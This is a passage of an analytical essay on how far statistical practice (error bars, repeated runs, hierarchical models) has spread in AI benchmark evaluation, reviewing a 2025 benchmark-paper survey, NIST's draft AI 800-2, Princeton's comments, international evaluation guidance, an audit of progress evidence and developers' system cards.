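Since Miller's 2024 paper on error bars, researchers have published many statistical methods for AI evaluation, and several free packages now implement them. Their availability doesn't show that evaluators use them. Better evidence would come from official guidance, the analyses that evaluation bodies run, and above all the results that AI companies publish when they release a system. Any of these can change without the others. A government can recommend error bars that nobody reports, and a specialist team can fit hierarchical models for years while companies continue to report only percentages in their release announcements.

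### One benchmark paper in six

The best baseline is a count in *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review led by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI system, to narrow these to 522. Human experts then removed another 77, leaving 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

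One expert coded each paper with a shared questionnaire, and a second expert sorted the answers into fixed categories. About 71 of the papers (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The 16% probably overstates the share of papers whose error bars match their claims, because the reviewers counted any kind of uncertainty estimate. In a worked example, they credit GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for reporting standard deviations over several runs, which don't capture the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

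The coding of the papers adds some doubt. Two experts independently coded 46 of them, and their agreement averaged 0.52 over 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer 76% of the time. Agreement on the statistics question was probably better, because an error bar is easier to recognize than a contested definition, but the true share could easily differ from 16% by a few points.

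The larger limitation is that the newest papers in the review date from 2024, the year of Miller's paper, so the count describes practice before most of the new methods could have spread. It also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review and the scores that companies publish for their own systems.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey from June 2026, still relies on the 16% figure. It sensibly cautions that a difference between systems isn't necessarily noise just because it was reported without an error bar. If a paper reports a 20-point lead on 1,000 independent items, a reader can work out that the standard error is at most 2.2 points and accept the result. To judge a two-point lead, the reader would need to know which items each system passed.

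A repeat could use far fewer than the original 445 papers. If the share had doubled to 32%, a random sample of about 75 papers from 2025 and 2026, coded in the same way, would have more than an 80% chance of detecting the change.

### NIST's draft

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a first draft of AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark evaluations. It is separate from AI 800-3, the report on statistical models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The guide is for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems.

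Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft's statistical advice practice by practice. The draft identifies two sources of variation in a score, the system's own randomness and the hypothetical sampling of test items. These are the within-item and between-item variances from the invented programming benchmark. The draft warns that an analysis may not account for other factors, such as prompt format. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results beside the totals, and it lists the release of transcripts, the full records of a system's work, as an emerging practice. It also says evaluators should qualify the claims they make from their results.

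An organization that did all of this would give outsiders most of what they need for a paired comparison or a mixed model. But the advice is only to "consider" publishing item-level results, so an organization can follow it without publishing them. There is also no penalty for ignoring the draft.

The guide also still seems to be a draft. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version had appeared by late November. By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, which the center opened for comment on 24 November. The new draft covers tests of how much AI systems help people, like the biology trial with nine successes.

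### Princeton's case for repeated runs

The Princeton researchers based their comments on a study of 14 systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times, reworded instructions, changed data formats, simulated software faults, and compared each system's stated confidence with its results. They used twelve metrics to measure four properties: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and how much harm the failures would do.

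Among systems released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. These gains are hard to compare because accuracy and the reliability index use different scales, so a small rise on one could matter as much in practice as a large rise on the other. The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks.

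Their argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on that trend. Equal scores can result from different patterns of failure, as with the penguin and fallacy questions in NIST's demonstration. A company can avoid using a system for tasks it always fails, but it can't plan around failures that occur on different tasks from one run to the next. A single run doesn't show which kind of failure a system has.

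NIST's draft treats the number of trials as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead. They also want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of each task, describe the worst outcomes as well as the average, and stop presenting a single run as proof of a reliable capability.

Five runs per task are enough to estimate the average run-to-run variation over a whole benchmark, but they give little information about any one task. A system that passes a task 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time, and so look perfectly reliable on that task. Five runs also cost about five times as much as one.

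The study also shows how wrong answer keys can distort these statistics. The researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When they used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores improved for almost every system. Suppose a system is right every time and states 99% confidence, but 5% of the answer keys are wrong. Its measured accuracy is 95%, so it seems overconfident by four points when it is actually underconfident by one. Evaluators need to check the items before measuring reliability.

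### Guidance from ten governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with *Best Practice* in July 2026. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test systems that other organizations built, and it covers existing automated tests.

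On statistics, the guidance recommends that evaluators:

- report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals
- use a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of items
- run several trials per item and record how many
- check AI judges against human grades on a representative sample, and consider methods such as prediction-powered inference
- keep full logs of the system's answers and the judge's decisions

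It also describes preregistration, in which evaluators fix their approach before collecting data, as best practice.

An evaluator who followed this list would do better than most of the papers in the 2025 review. But the advice on intervals is a single sentence in a list of common problems, and it doesn't specify whether to report an interval for benchmark accuracy or the wider one for generalized accuracy. The advice on logs is to keep them, which helps outsiders only if the evaluator publishes them.

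One recommendation has a statistical cost. To stop evaluators from tuning prompts to the test items, the guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and only 20–30% for the final score. On the invented benchmark, with 80% accuracy and one trial per item, the standard error for generalized accuracy would rise as follows:

| Items in the final score | Standard error |
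|---|---|
| All 200 | 2.8 points |
| 60 (30%) | 5.2 points |
| 40 (20%) | 6.3 points |

The split removes a bias that no interval would reveal, so it can be worth the loss of precision, but 70–80% of the items is a lot to use for choosing a prompt. According to a footnote, these shares are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. With 30 items for tuning and 170 for the final score, the standard error would be 3.1 points.

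The guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or uplift, or how to interpret results. Several of the hardest statistical problems in safety testing arise in these areas, because trials are expensive and failures can be rare. The network says many of its practices also apply to agents and refers evaluators to other documents for the rest.

None of this is binding. The closest thing to an obligation is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, cited in another footnote. It requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but signing it is voluntary. A company can hardly show that a result is reproducible without estimating how much it varies, so the code may lead signatories to do more than they would on advice alone.

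The two guides are also weaker evidence of a consensus than they first appear. The network built its guidance on existing documents, "most notably including NIST AI 800-2", so the second guide partly repeats the first. The network also treats NIST AI 800-2, which is a draft, as established best practice.

### Who fits statistical models?

Some evaluators already use explicit statistical models. AISI built HiBayES, Epoch AI fits a curve to benchmark averages, and METR fits one to task lengths. Costa cites CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which combined an item response theory estimate of capability with a fixed harness, token budgets and cost measurements. These organizations are specialized, and most developed the methods they use, so their work is weak evidence about what other evaluators do.

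For everyone else, the only evidence is general impressions. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, reports that regression-free methods remain common among evaluators. The 2026 ICML paper *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* makes the stronger claim that hierarchical models "remain largely absent from AI evaluation practice", but its abstract gives no count. The researchers also put their models into the HiBayES package to encourage adoption, so they have some interest in describing a gap that the package would fill.

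Even so, they are probably right. A paper that uses a hierarchical model to compare systems has an uncertainty estimate, so it would fall within the 16% in the 2025 review. At most 16% of the reviewed papers can therefore have used hierarchical models, and the share was presumably far lower, because the 16% also includes every paper with only a simple error bar or significance test.

A low share isn't necessarily a failure, because an evaluator who compares two systems on the same few hundred independent items needs only a paired test. It would be more useful to know how many evaluations with grouped items, repeated trials or several harnesses use a method that accounts for them, but nobody seems to have counted.

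Even when a specialized body is involved, the public may see only a percentage. CAISSI worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop reports that about 30 systems were typically 50% accurate and that the best reached roughly 67%, but gives no interval for either figure. If the questions are independent, the standard 95% interval for 67% runs from 63% to 71%. Journalists often leave out intervals that a technical report contains, so we can't tell from the article how Scale analysed its data.

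### An audit of progress evidence

Costa's audit of the data behind forecasts of AI progress, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026, is the closest thing to a recent survey of published evidence. It covers 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 with openly available weights. Costa recorded 144 events, such as releases, test results and corrections, and classed 71 as substantive quantitative evidence.

Of those 71, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon work. Costa expresses this concentration as an effective number of sources, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each source's share of the results. The audit's 16 sources gave 1.85, compared with 16 if all were equally represented.

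The 73.2% figure probably overstates METR's share. The audit includes both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 of METR's results. METR found that the two horizons give almost the same information about a system. If each system counted once, METR would supply 26 of 45 results, or 58%. Costa also chose systems partly for a planned analysis of computing power and capability, and describes the collection as an audit sample rather than a census.

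A 58% share is still high enough to matter. Much of this evidence meets a higher standard than a bare percentage because METR publishes intervals and explains its statistical model. But the results all use the same tasks and human completion times, so collecting more from the same programme wouldn't expose an error that affects them all. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon, and only seven systems had both a horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them.

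The audit examines where evidence comes from and whether an analyst can combine it. It doesn't record how often published scores have error bars, so it can't show whether the 16% figure has changed.

### What developers publish

Companies describe their tests of new systems in system cards, which are the main place to look for routine reporting. No published study appears to have tracked the statistics in these documents over time, so the evidence consists of scattered observations, such as Miller's remark about the intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report. Miller works at Anthropic, but that does not show that the company uses Miller's methods in every table it publishes.

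A researcher could start by comparing the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with one predecessor from 2023 or 2024 from each company. For each headline result, the researcher would need to record:

- the number of trials per item
- whether the card gives an interval
- how the company calculated it
- whether the item-level results are public

A search for "±" wouldn't be enough, because a standard deviation over five runs can look the same as an interval that accounts for the choice of items. An average over several trials doesn't replace an interval either, because it doesn't show how much uncertainty is left.

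Four cards would be a useful sample of current practice but couldn't establish a trend. Suppose the two newer cards had intervals and the two older ones didn't. If two of the four cards had intervals and age made no difference, those two would be the newer ones one time in six by chance. Counting every result separately wouldn't fix this. Results in the same card usually share a format set by one company, so 50 of them are closer to one observation than to 50.

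A researcher would need about 110 independent documents from each period to detect a doubling from 16% to 32% with 80% power. The leading companies may not have published that many. But a researcher could code every system card those companies have released, and the share with intervals in each year would describe their reporting exactly, with no sampling error.
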